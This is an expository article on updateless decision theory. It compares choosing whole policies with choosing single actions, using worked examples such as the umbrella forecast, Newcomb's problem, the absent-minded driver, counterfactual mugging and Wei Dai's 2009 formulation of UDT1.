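# Updateless decision theory: choosing a whole policy versus choosing an action

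## How choosing a policy differs from choosing an action

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that others can copy or predict. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009. He treats the agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output. He ranks the program's options by how well they do on average over everything the agent thought possible at the start, including situations that the input has since ruled out. In Dai's original version, UDT1, the agent looks for the best output for the input it received. In his 2010 revision, UDT1.1, the agent looks for the best table of outputs, with an entry for every input it might have received, and then returns the entry for the input it did receive. The two searches lead to the same behaviour in most everyday problems, and problems in which they differ take some care to construct.

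### The vocabulary

In decision theory, an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities, numbers measuring how much it wants something, to outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the orthodox view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Dai keeps that rule but changes the probabilities used in the average and, in UDT1.1, the options the agent ranks.

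An *input*, or observation, is everything the agent's program receives when it decides, including its memories. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats any persistent internal state as part of the observation, so an agent that remembers yesterday's choice has a different input from one that has forgotten it. An *output*, or action, is what the program returns for one input.

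A *policy* is a function that assigns an output to every possible input. With k outputs available at each of m inputs, there are k to the power m policies, so the number grows quickly as inputs are added. *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, gives the example of an agent that may hear any of three weather forecasts and can take an umbrella or leave it. This agent has eight policies. In another example, an agent decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire department, and it has 1,024 policies.

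*Prior expected utility* is expected utility under the probabilities that the agent held before any input arrived. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it for a whole policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over complete histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent's program implements f. No input appears anywhere in the formula, so an agent could do the whole calculation in advance. A policy that scores at least as high as every other is *ex ante optimal*.

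A *predictor* is a person or machine that works out what the agent's program would return and acts on the result. An *instance* is one place where the program runs, or where someone predicts it accurately, such as a copy of the agent in another room or the model of the agent in a predictor's head. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum even if they differ in design and have no contact.

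Discussions of updateless decision theory usually start from two rival theories, causal and evidential decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory picks the act that it expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs the act, whether the act causes that outcome or is only a sign of it.

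### Whether to update, and what to compare

When an input arrives, an agent normally updates by discarding the possibilities that conflict with the input and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. An *updateless* agent chooses without updating and uses the input only to find which entry of its policy to fill in or look up.

An updateless agent can rank either the outputs available at its present input or whole policies. Demski and colleagues write a rule for each, using prior probabilities and letting π* stand for the agent's own policy. An agent comparing outputs at input o picks the a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a). An agent comparing policies picks the π that maximises E(u | π* = π). The formulas differ only in whether the agent supposes a single output or its whole policy.

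Counterfactual mugging, a well-known puzzle, shows that updating can change an agent's decision even when choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an output. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. The agent knows these rules and sees the coin land on heads. An agent that updates refuses, because paying would lose it $10 and gain it nothing. An updateless agent still counts the tails case, so it values paying at ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45 and refusing at $0, and it pays. The agent has a choice to make at only one input, so each of its two outputs corresponds to one policy, and ranking the outputs is the same as ranking the policies.

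Somebody who finds this payment absurd is objecting to updatelessness, and similar objections have been raised outside UDT. Some decision theorists have defended "resolute" choice, in which an agent sticks to the strategy it judged best at the outset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this makes sense on the standard reading of a decision problem, since an agent that acts against its present preferences to honour an old plan seems to defy the notion of preference. This charge does not literally apply to an updateless agent, which still ranks outputs as it did at the start and so does not act against its present preferences. Whether anyone ought to have such preferences remains open to dispute, but that dispute does not require comparing policies.

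### An umbrella and a forecast

The next problem has no predictors. Rain has probability ½, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whether the day turns out wet or dry, so half of all forecasts are of rain. Taking an umbrella has utility 6 in any weather. Leaving it has utility 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The agent's program receives the forecast and returns "take" or "leave".

After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella yields 6, and leaving it yields 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. After a dry forecast the figures are 6 and 0.8 × 10 = 8. Each policy picks one figure from each pair:

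| Policy | Average after a forecast of rain | Average after a dry forecast | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Never take it | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Follow the forecast | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reverse the forecast | 2 | 6 | 4 |

An agent that compares whole policies computes the last column and follows the forecast. An agent that waits for the forecast and then compares only two outputs also follows the forecast, since it takes the umbrella if the forecast is rain (6 > 2) and leaves it if the forecast is dry weather (8 > 6).

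The reason is general. Suppose that prior expected utility is a sum with one term for each input, and that each term depends only on the output at its own input:

EU(π) = Σₒ Vₒ(π(o)).

Then the best policy consists of the best outputs:

max over π of EU(π) = Σₒ (max over a of Vₒ(a)).

No policy can do better than the right-hand side, because none of the policy's terms can exceed the maximum for that input. Some policy reaches it, because a policy can combine any output at one input with any output at another. This is the *separability condition*. Where it holds, the agent at one input can also ignore what its program does at the others, because their terms are the same whichever output it picks and so cancel out of the comparison.

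Updating doesn't change which action is best in the umbrella problem. Each input adds a term to a policy's expected payoff, equal to the probability of that input times the average payoff after it. For a forecast of rain, the terms for the two actions are ½ × 6 = 3 and ½ × 2 = 1. An agent that updates divides both by ½ and compares 6 with 2. The same action wins, because dividing two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

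Choosing the best action for each observation can take far less computation than comparing whole policies. The same method works for the three-forecast version at artint.info, where rain has probability 0.3 and the payoffs are different. It requires six numbers, one for each combination of forecast and action, instead of an evaluation of all eight policies. Leaving the umbrella is better after a sunny forecast (49 against 12.95) and a cloudy one (14 against 8.05), and taking it is better after a rainy one (14 against 7). The three higher numbers add up to 77, which is the prior expected utility of the best policy. With ten yes-or-no signals instead of a forecast, an agent with two possible actions would need 2,048 such numbers, whereas the number of policies would have 309 digits.

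When decisions follow one another, the value of an output at one input can depend on outputs at later ones. Checking for smoke, for example, costs 20 and is worth the money only if the agent will react to what it sees. The agent can still avoid searching all 1,024 policies by working backwards. It first decides whether to call the fire department. At that point its input contains the report it received, whether it checked, and whether it saw smoke, so it can find the best answer for each such input without knowing what the policy prescribes elsewhere. It then uses those answers to compare checking with not checking.

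This backward procedure relies on memory. According to Artint.info, it is guaranteed to work for "no-forgetting" agents, which make decisions in a fixed order and remember at each one what they did and knew before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economist Peter Hammond argued similarly that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way can carry out any plan it judges best at the start, because it will not want to depart from it later. Critics have attacked his argument, largely to defend theories that give up some of the axioms behind expected utility. An agent that keeps those axioms and its memory, in a world where nobody predicts or copies it, has little reason to care whether it chooses policies or actions.

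### What copies and predictors change

Separability fails when a payoff depends jointly on the agent's outputs at several inputs. This could hardly happen in the umbrella problem, because only one forecast arrives each day and the payoff doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after the other. It can happen when a problem includes copies of the agent or a predictor, because the payoff can then depend on what the agent does, or would do, after other inputs.

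The standard case of prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that it would take both. The predictor has already filled or not filled the box. The standard case of copying is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, know that they reason alike, and each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent's winnings are the same in both problems:

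| Agent's choice | Predictor foresaw one box, or twin cooperates | Predictor foresaw two boxes, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| One box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better by $1,000 in either column. A causal decision theorist reasons that the choice cannot affect the column, and so takes both boxes and defects against a twin. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the column. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box goes with an average of $990,000 and taking both with $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box and, by similar reasoning, cooperates with a sufficiently similar twin. A UDT agent also takes one box, because its program returns the same output wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model.

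According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer the complaint that their agents end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, but they insist that taking one box is irrational once the box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the problem is rigged. They argue that the predictor pays for a predictable choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to make that choice.

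These two problems do not distinguish an agent that compares outputs from one that compares policies. The twins have the same information, and the predictor models the agent as facing the same input it will actually face. With only one input, there is only one output to choose, and it is the same everywhere the program runs. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to let the agent choose among policies, but that this makes no difference in any of the problems in their paper. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what follows from a choice, rather than whether the agent chooses an output or a policy.

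Choosing an output differs from choosing a policy only if the instances receive different inputs and a payoff depends on their outputs jointly. Adding one payment to the umbrella example is enough. Suppose a neighbour who can predict the agent's program pays the agent 4, whatever the weather, if the program would return the same output to both forecasts. (Instead of a prediction, the neighbour could use a copy of the agent in another town that received the opposite forecast.) Always taking the umbrella is now worth 10 and never taking it 9, while following the forecast is still worth 7 and reversing it 4.

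When the agent hears a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is better, by 10 to 4, if its program would also take it on a dry forecast, but leaving it is better, by 9 to 7, if its program would leave it on a dry forecast. This input therefore no longer has a best output on its own. "Never take it" is now a *locally optimal* policy, because changing the output for either input alone makes the result worse. The ex ante optimal policy is "always take it", and reaching it from "never take it" requires changing both outputs together.

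An agent that compares single outputs must therefore guess what its program does elsewhere. Let q be its probability that the program takes the umbrella on the other forecast, and suppose it treats that output as independent of its current choice. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 7 + 3q and leaving it is worth 9 − 5q, so the agent takes it only if q exceeds ¼. After a dry forecast, the threshold is ⅝. An agent that starts out fairly sure that it leaves the umbrella at home will therefore leave it under both forecasts. Its belief about itself will be correct, but it will get 9 when it could have got 10. In Dai's own 2010 counterexample, two numbered copies earn money only by answering differently, so the best output again depends on what the program outputs elsewhere.

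How common such problems are depends on what predictors are like. Counterfactual mugging is separable even though it involves a predictor. But the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out in *UDT1.01* (2024) that a capable predictor considering four situations, with two possible actions in each, can attach any payoff to each of the sixteen combinations of actions. A sum of separate terms has only eight numbers, two for each situation, so most of the payoff schemes such a predictor could set up are not sums.

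## The absent-minded driver and the conflict between plan and act, 1997 to 2009

An agent that forgets can be in much the same position as one that has been copied. If someone faces the same choice twice, and the second time cannot tell that there was a first, both instances of that person receive the same input, so any policy they adopt applies to both. Game theorists class such cases as *imperfect recall*, in which an agent loses information it once had. They mostly left the subject alone after Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), reopened it with a story about a driver.

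### A plan the driver wants to abandon

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads to his house, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in advance, but he cannot leave himself a note.

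Suppose he cannot randomise. He then has two policies. Leaving whenever he sees an exit is worth 0, and driving on whenever he sees one is worth 1, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving would therefore be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 on average, twice as much as the motel. He now wants to leave, although his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he was always certain to reach an exit.

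Deciding to exit undermines itself too. A driver who always exits never reaches the second exit, so he must be at the first, and he should drive on. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed this circularity, but thought the example exposed a real conflict between two principles. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The other is that a person should maximise expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs at the time.

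### Letting the driver randomise

The driver does better if he can toss a weighted coin at each exit. Let p be the probability that he drives on. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his prior expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, with an average payoff of 4/3. Even a fair coin would get him 1.25. Randomising helps because he needs to act differently at the two exits and has no other way to do so. The mathematician John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising gains nothing without absent-mindedness. The prior expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities used at any one input, so the agent loses nothing by putting all the weight on the best output.

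The conflict survives the coin. Over many trips with p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three. Of every five exits he sees, then, three are first exits, and he should believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. (For any p the figure is 1/(1 + p).) Now let him reconsider, and let x be the probability of driving on that he will use at this exit and at any later one. He expects

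3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x) = 1.6 + 1.2x − 1.8x².

Keeping to x = 2/3 gives 1.6, but x = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he wants to raise his chance of leaving from 1/3 to 2/3. By this calculation, a driver who reached an exit would still want to follow his plan only if it was to leave with probability 5/9. That plan averages about 1.19 a trip, which is less than he would get by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

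*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, describes a version of the puzzle in which the driver runs a computer program at each exit to find out what rationality requires. He can then type Y to carry out the program's answer, or N to replace the program with one that drives on with some other fixed probability for the rest of the trip. Suppose the program's answer is to drive on with probability 2/3, the replacement would drive on with probability 1/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. His expected payoff is then 1.8 if he types N and 1.6 if he types Y.

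But a driver who types N will not average 1.8. If the argument persuades him at one exit, it persuades him at the first exit of every trip, because his input there is the same. He would therefore use x = 1/3 throughout and average 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1. The belief of 3/5 is right for a driver who has kept to the plan so far, but he uses it to justify departing from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a more general form of this difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of decision theory, required the possible states of the world to be independent of the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he does at exits.

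### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein report their argument, the driver at an exit can decide only what to do at that exit, because he isn't at the other one. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while knowing that he goes through the same reasoning at both.

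Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. His two options come out as follows:

- Leaving pays 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on pays 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

He has no reason to prefer either action, so he has no reason to depart from the plan of tossing his weighted coin. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They presented it as one reasonable way to model the driver, whereas Aumann and his co-authors thought it was the only correct way.

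The tie arises because the plan is the best one. If the driver expects to drive on with probability q at the other exit, leaving is worth 4q/(1 + q) and driving on is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). The difference is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), and its numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p² at p = q. So the driver prefers to drive on exactly when a slightly higher chance of driving on would have made a better plan. At the best plan the slope is zero, so he is indifferent. If he had planned to leave with probability 5/9, he would prefer to drive on, because he would value it 12/13 more than leaving.

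Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes the check if the agent can randomise. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) extends this result to a negotiation in which the person answering offers is absent-minded. The policy she would commit to beforehand is still optimal when she receives an offer.

The result depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. He could instead take the prior probability of each complete trip and divide it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. With p = 2/3, he would then give the first exit probability 2/3, and driving on would have an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for leaving. Piccione and Rubinstein did not claim to know which method was right, though they showed that an agent who divides probabilities in this way can accept bets that lose money on average.

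The driver also expects 1.6 at an exit, though the plan was worth only 4/3 in the bar. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this kind of shift with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves with probability ½ at each of the two exits, and someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the chance is 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. Both figures are correct. A passenger who buys at every exit buys two tickets on trips that get past the first exit and one on the rest, and makes $5 a trip on average. The probabilities at the exits are correct for bets offered at each exit, but the driver gets only one payoff per trip.

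### What local checking cannot find

So a driver who has made the best plan can keep to it without judging it a mistake. But a driver who only checks his action at each exit may not arrive at the best plan. With perfect recall he could rely on such checks, because a policy that no single change can improve at any input, including inputs the agent does not expect to reach, is optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein use another example to show that this fails when the agent forgets. A person chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Two rights are worth 2, two lefts are worth 1, and a mixture is worth 0. Someone who expects to go left on the other occasion should go left on this one, so "left, left" passes the check although it is worth half as much as "right, right". It is locally optimal, as never taking the umbrella was when the neighbour paid for consistency.

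If the driver cannot randomise, he has the opposite problem, because no policy passes. If he expects to drive on at the other exit, leaving at this one looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. If he expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first, and driving on looks better, with a payoff of 4 against 0. When he plans in the bar, however, his best policy is still clear. He should drive past both exits and stay at the motel.

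Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, went further and argued for reformulating such problems so that no agent meets the same decision point twice on one path. His driver becomes two agents, equally likely to act first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, they arrive at the familiar 1/3 chance of leaving. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the two agents have another stable arrangement, in which one always leaves and the other always drives on. This yields 2 on average, which no single absent-minded driver can achieve, since he cannot know which of the two agents he is.

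Aumann and his co-authors knew that an inferior plan could pass their check. They answered that the driver can coordinate his two actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. This is reasonable, but it means that the plan is selected entirely at that stage, and the check at the exit only confirms that it is safe to follow. Piccione and Rubinstein also questioned the assumption behind the check. They asked why the driver should regard a change of action now as a single event, rather than as evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on much the same question, although the driver's case involves no predictor.

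### Carrying out the plan

Doing what one planned is called resolute choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen had defended it in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The driver is an easy case for this view because he learns nothing new along the way and his preferences don't change. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but said they had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. Aumann and colleagues also concluded that "one should do what one planned to do".

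In a September 2009 post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why professional theorists had gone to such trouble over the driver's reasoning at the exit when he could just remember the best plan, or work it out again on the spot, and act on it. If he can work it out on the spot, he need never have made a plan in the bar. Dai complained that the local check was more complicated than planning, that several policies could pass it though only one was best, and that none passed when the driver could not randomise. He guessed that Aumann and his co-authors were looking for a rule that human beings could accept, and that ignoring the probability of being at the first exit seemed too alien to them.

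Dai's criticism is sound if one wants a procedure for choosing. But Aumann, Hart and Perry set out to show that a driver with the best plan has no motive to break it, and the criticism is less damaging to that claim. Dai also wrote that they never argued against simply following the plan, and in fact they recommended it. As one commenter on the post pointed out, they rejected the idea that an agent choosing for himself also chooses for everyone who reasons identically. UDT depends on something close to that idea.

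Another commenter tried to put the probability of being at the first exit back into the calculation. If the driver averages his payoff over all the exits he sees, with belief 1/(1 + p), he gets (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. As the commenter explained, this counts a trip past both exits twice, although it pays only once. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53. They argue that it is the only policy that protects the driver against a series of bets, made at different times, that together guarantee a loss. If nobody is offering him bets, it costs him a little on every trip:

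| How the driver chooses | Probability of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan made in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Highest average over exits seen | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| No wish to revise the rest of the trip | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Best plan without randomising | 1 | 1.00 |

Dai conceded in the comments that UDT gives the right action without using any probability of being at the first exit, and that this left it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. He also added a solution in terms of UDT1, his theory at the time. The driver's program receives a random string at each exit and calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for one third of all possible strings. To do this, it compares ways of assigning outputs to all the strings together, although UDT1 as Dai had stated it chooses an output only for the input received.

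## UDT1 chooses one output for one input, 2009

Dai had set out UDT1 a month before he wrote about the driver. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) appeared in August on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Yudkowsky had told readers about a "timeless" decision theory that could handle Newcomb's problem and similar problems, but he hadn't published it. Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, so he built a theory from ideas on the site and some of his own. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

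### What follows from an output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm is a program S with access to its own source code. It receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. Answering "run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what S should be.

To compare Y with another output Z, the agent needs to know what difference the choice would make. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y instead of Z, and an agent that knows the calling program can trace the effects through the rest of that program's run. Dai calls these the *computational consequences* of the choice. *Logical consequences* are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S but do call S′, which has different code and always gives the same output as S. They can also arise from a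 looser connection, for example if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

A predictor's model of the agent is a subroutine of this kind, so the prediction is a logical consequence of the output even if the predictor made it the day before. Dai told Yudkowsky that he had reached this view through physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. He asked what consequences could be, other than logical ones, if that hypothesis is true.

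A causal decision theorist could object, as one critic of UDT1 did, that the same situation can be written as a program in more than one way. If the predictor's model is a separate subroutine whose result stays fixed while S's output varies, the calculation favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The critic worried that UDT1 might get its answer from a description that already assumes that answer.

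### The rule

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program that is, it has a list of world programs P₁, P₂, and so on. A complete run of a world program is an *execution history*. The agent's utility function U ranks lists of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, one history for each world program. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each world program and a utility for each history are enough to define U.

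When X arrives, the agent takes each possible output Y in turn. It looks inside the world programs and forms a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories, which represents what it expects to happen if S returns Y on input X. It then returns the output

Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩).

Y affects this sum through the subscript, because each candidate output has its own distribution. One reader had asked how Y could matter, since neither factor seems to be a function of it. McAllister makes the dependence explicit by writing the probability as M(X, Y, E), where E is the whole list of histories. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible E.

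X and Y specify S's output on only one input. If a payoff also depends on what S returns on other inputs, UDT1 has to infer those outputs from the distribution, much as the umbrella carrier had to guess what its program did on the other forecast.

Dai calls whatever produces these distributions the *mathematical intuition* subroutine. An agent can have its own source code and still be unable to work out everything that follows from it, so it needs probabilities for mathematical facts. Dai left open how it should get them, and described even maximising expected utility under this sort of uncertainty as a placeholder. McAllister adds that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the world programs' code the subroutine can read. The subroutine needs only enough information to assign the probabilities.

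A commenter on Dai's post proposed a version without guesswork, in which the world program would contain clearly marked calls to an "oracle" that returns the agent's future output. The agent would replace the oracle's answer with each of its options in turn, run the world program, and keep the option with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, "one box" would yield $1,000,000 and "two boxes" $1,000. Dai replied that whoever writes the problem in this form may already have solved most of it. An agent that met a predictor in real life would have to find out for itself which parts of the world depended on its output. No algorithm can answer every such question about arbitrary programs (Rice's theorem), so Dai expected the agent to use methods that are sometimes wrong.

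He also found a case in which a more powerful mathematical intuition does harm. Two similar programs play a prisoner's dilemma, one moving after the other. The second program has more computing power and can simulate the first exactly. Once it has computed the first program's move, it treats that move as independent of its own output, so it defects. The first program predicts this and defects too. Because UDT1 optimises only the output, the second program cannot decide against running the simulation.

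### Why there is no updating step

In the simple case, where the agent's preferences about each world are independent, the value of returning Y on input X is

Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(Y),

where pᵢ is the prior probability of world program Pᵢ and uᵢ(Y) is the average utility of its history if S returns Y on X. Now suppose that Pᵢ never calls S with X and is logically independent of what S returns there. Its term is then the same for every Y and cannot affect which output wins. *Towards a New Decision Theory* therefore lets the agent ignore such programs without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

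In the umbrella problem this has the same effect as updating, because the agent's answer to a forecast of rain makes no difference on days with a dry forecast. The effect differs when a world that the input rules out contains a prediction of the agent's answer to that input.

Yudkowsky noticed that the rule gives odd results even without predictors. Suppose someone flips a fair coin. On tails, one person wakes in a red room. On heads, one copy of that person wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. If someone who wakes in a red room reasons as if she were a random draw from everyone in her world, she will be almost certain of tails, because on heads almost everyone sees green. But each world program calls S with the input "red" exactly once, so a UDT1 agent in a red room gives the two worlds equal weight and bets as if the chance of tails were still one half. Yudkowsky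 called this "a huge bullet to bite" and said he did not yet see how to interpret such behaviour as a belief about anything.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's main example was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had introduced that March in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). In Nesov's version, the predictor, Omega, is always honest, the payment is $100, and the reward is $10,000. To make the request as unattractive as possible, Nesov specified that the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it has had no chance to sign a contract to pay, and that it will never meet Omega again.

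Dai writes the game as a short program. The agent begins with a balance of $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program calls a prediction routine, which works out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, and with utility equal to the balance, the two outputs compare like this:

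| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays. The advantage is $4,950, the figure Nesov had given for the expected gain.

Dai allows an imperfect predictor, as long as returning "give $100" makes the corresponding prediction sufficiently more likely. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so S should pay if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. A predictor that is right 51% of the time in either case is accurate enough.

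Choosing a single output is enough, as in the version with smaller stakes, because Dai's program never calls S with the input "tails" and the prediction routine also uses only the input "heads".

The prior matters a great deal, however. The puzzle in Nesov's post has a clear answer because it leaves out No-mega, a character invented by a commenter. No-mega gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to those who would have paid. No-mega asks no questions, so a world program containing it need never call S with Omega's request. The agent still can't ignore that program, because what happens in it depends on how S would answer. If the prior gives No-mega probability p and Omega's game probability 1 − p, paying gains (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing gains p × $10,000. The agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. If it began by thinking the two equally likely,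 it should refuse, even after Omega has asked for the money.

Other readers looked for a case in which paying would seem natural. One imagined a company selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, with two tickets left. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader thought you should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship to look after. And while Omega would have withheld the prize from someone unwilling to pay, nothing in the story indicates that the neighbour would have done the same. The example makes it easier to see why someone might honour a good bet after losing it, but it doesn't show that people should honour bets they never agreed to.

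### Ten balls in an urn

Dai's other worked example involves an urn of five red and five white balls, and no predictor. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball will be red. Its input is the list of colours drawn so far. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so it gets 0 for being certain and right, −1 for saying one half, and an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong.

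A Bayesian would state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, revising it after each draw. Dai wanted to show that UDT1 gives the same predictions without revising anything. Let h be a history of draws, F(h) the fraction of all possible orders that begin with h, r(h) the proportion of red among the balls left after h, and x(h) the agent's prediction. The average total score is

Σₕ F(h) · [r(h) · log₂ x(h) + (1 − r(h)) · log₂(1 − x(h))].

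Each prediction appears in only one term, so the problem is separable. Setting the slope of a term to zero gives r(h)/x(h) = (1 − r(h))/(1 − x(h)), so x(h) = r(h). The best prediction for each history, chosen on its own, is therefore part of the best policy.

Take the input "red", which the agent receives after one red draw. Four of the nine remaining balls are red. Before any draw, the probability of red followed by red is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and that of red followed by white is 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. Orders that begin with white never produce the input "red", so they add a constant that the agent can ignore. It has to maximise

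2/9 · log₂ x + 5/18 · log₂(1 − x),

and the answer is 4/9. That is also the probability a Bayesian would reach by updating.

In the sample run that Dai prints, the agent ends with a score of about −7.98. It would get the same score for any order of draws, because the 252 possible arrangements of the colours are equally likely and the probabilities it assigns to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. An agent that always gave each colour a probability of one half would score −10.

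Dai then mentions a cruder way for S to find its predictions. S could generate a random function from histories to predictions, compute the average score it would get by implementing that function, and repeat this many times. He meant this only as a brute-force approximation, and it would be very slow. S can face 671 histories, and if it drew each prediction uniformly between 0 and 1, fewer than one function in 10⁴⁶⁸ would come within 0.1 of the best prediction at every history.

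Still, the suggestion departs from the rule Dai had just stated, because the random search compares whole functions, as UDT1.1 would, while his formula compares outputs for the input received. In the urn problem, nobody could tell from the agent's predictions which method it was trying to follow.

### Outputs and strategies in the 2009 discussions

When Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on solving counterfactual mugging, Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for the solution without updating, as well as for inventing the problem, and that he had only understood what Nesov meant and put it more clearly. The idea had other forerunners. Gary Drescher said in the discussion that his book *Good and Real* (2006) had used the original coin-toss probabilities to argue for giving up a smaller sum in a similar case, though he thought Nesov's version was simpler and more dramatic. Dai had posted something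 like the idea to a mailing list in 2001, and remembered thinking that probably nobody could practise such an alien way of making decisions.

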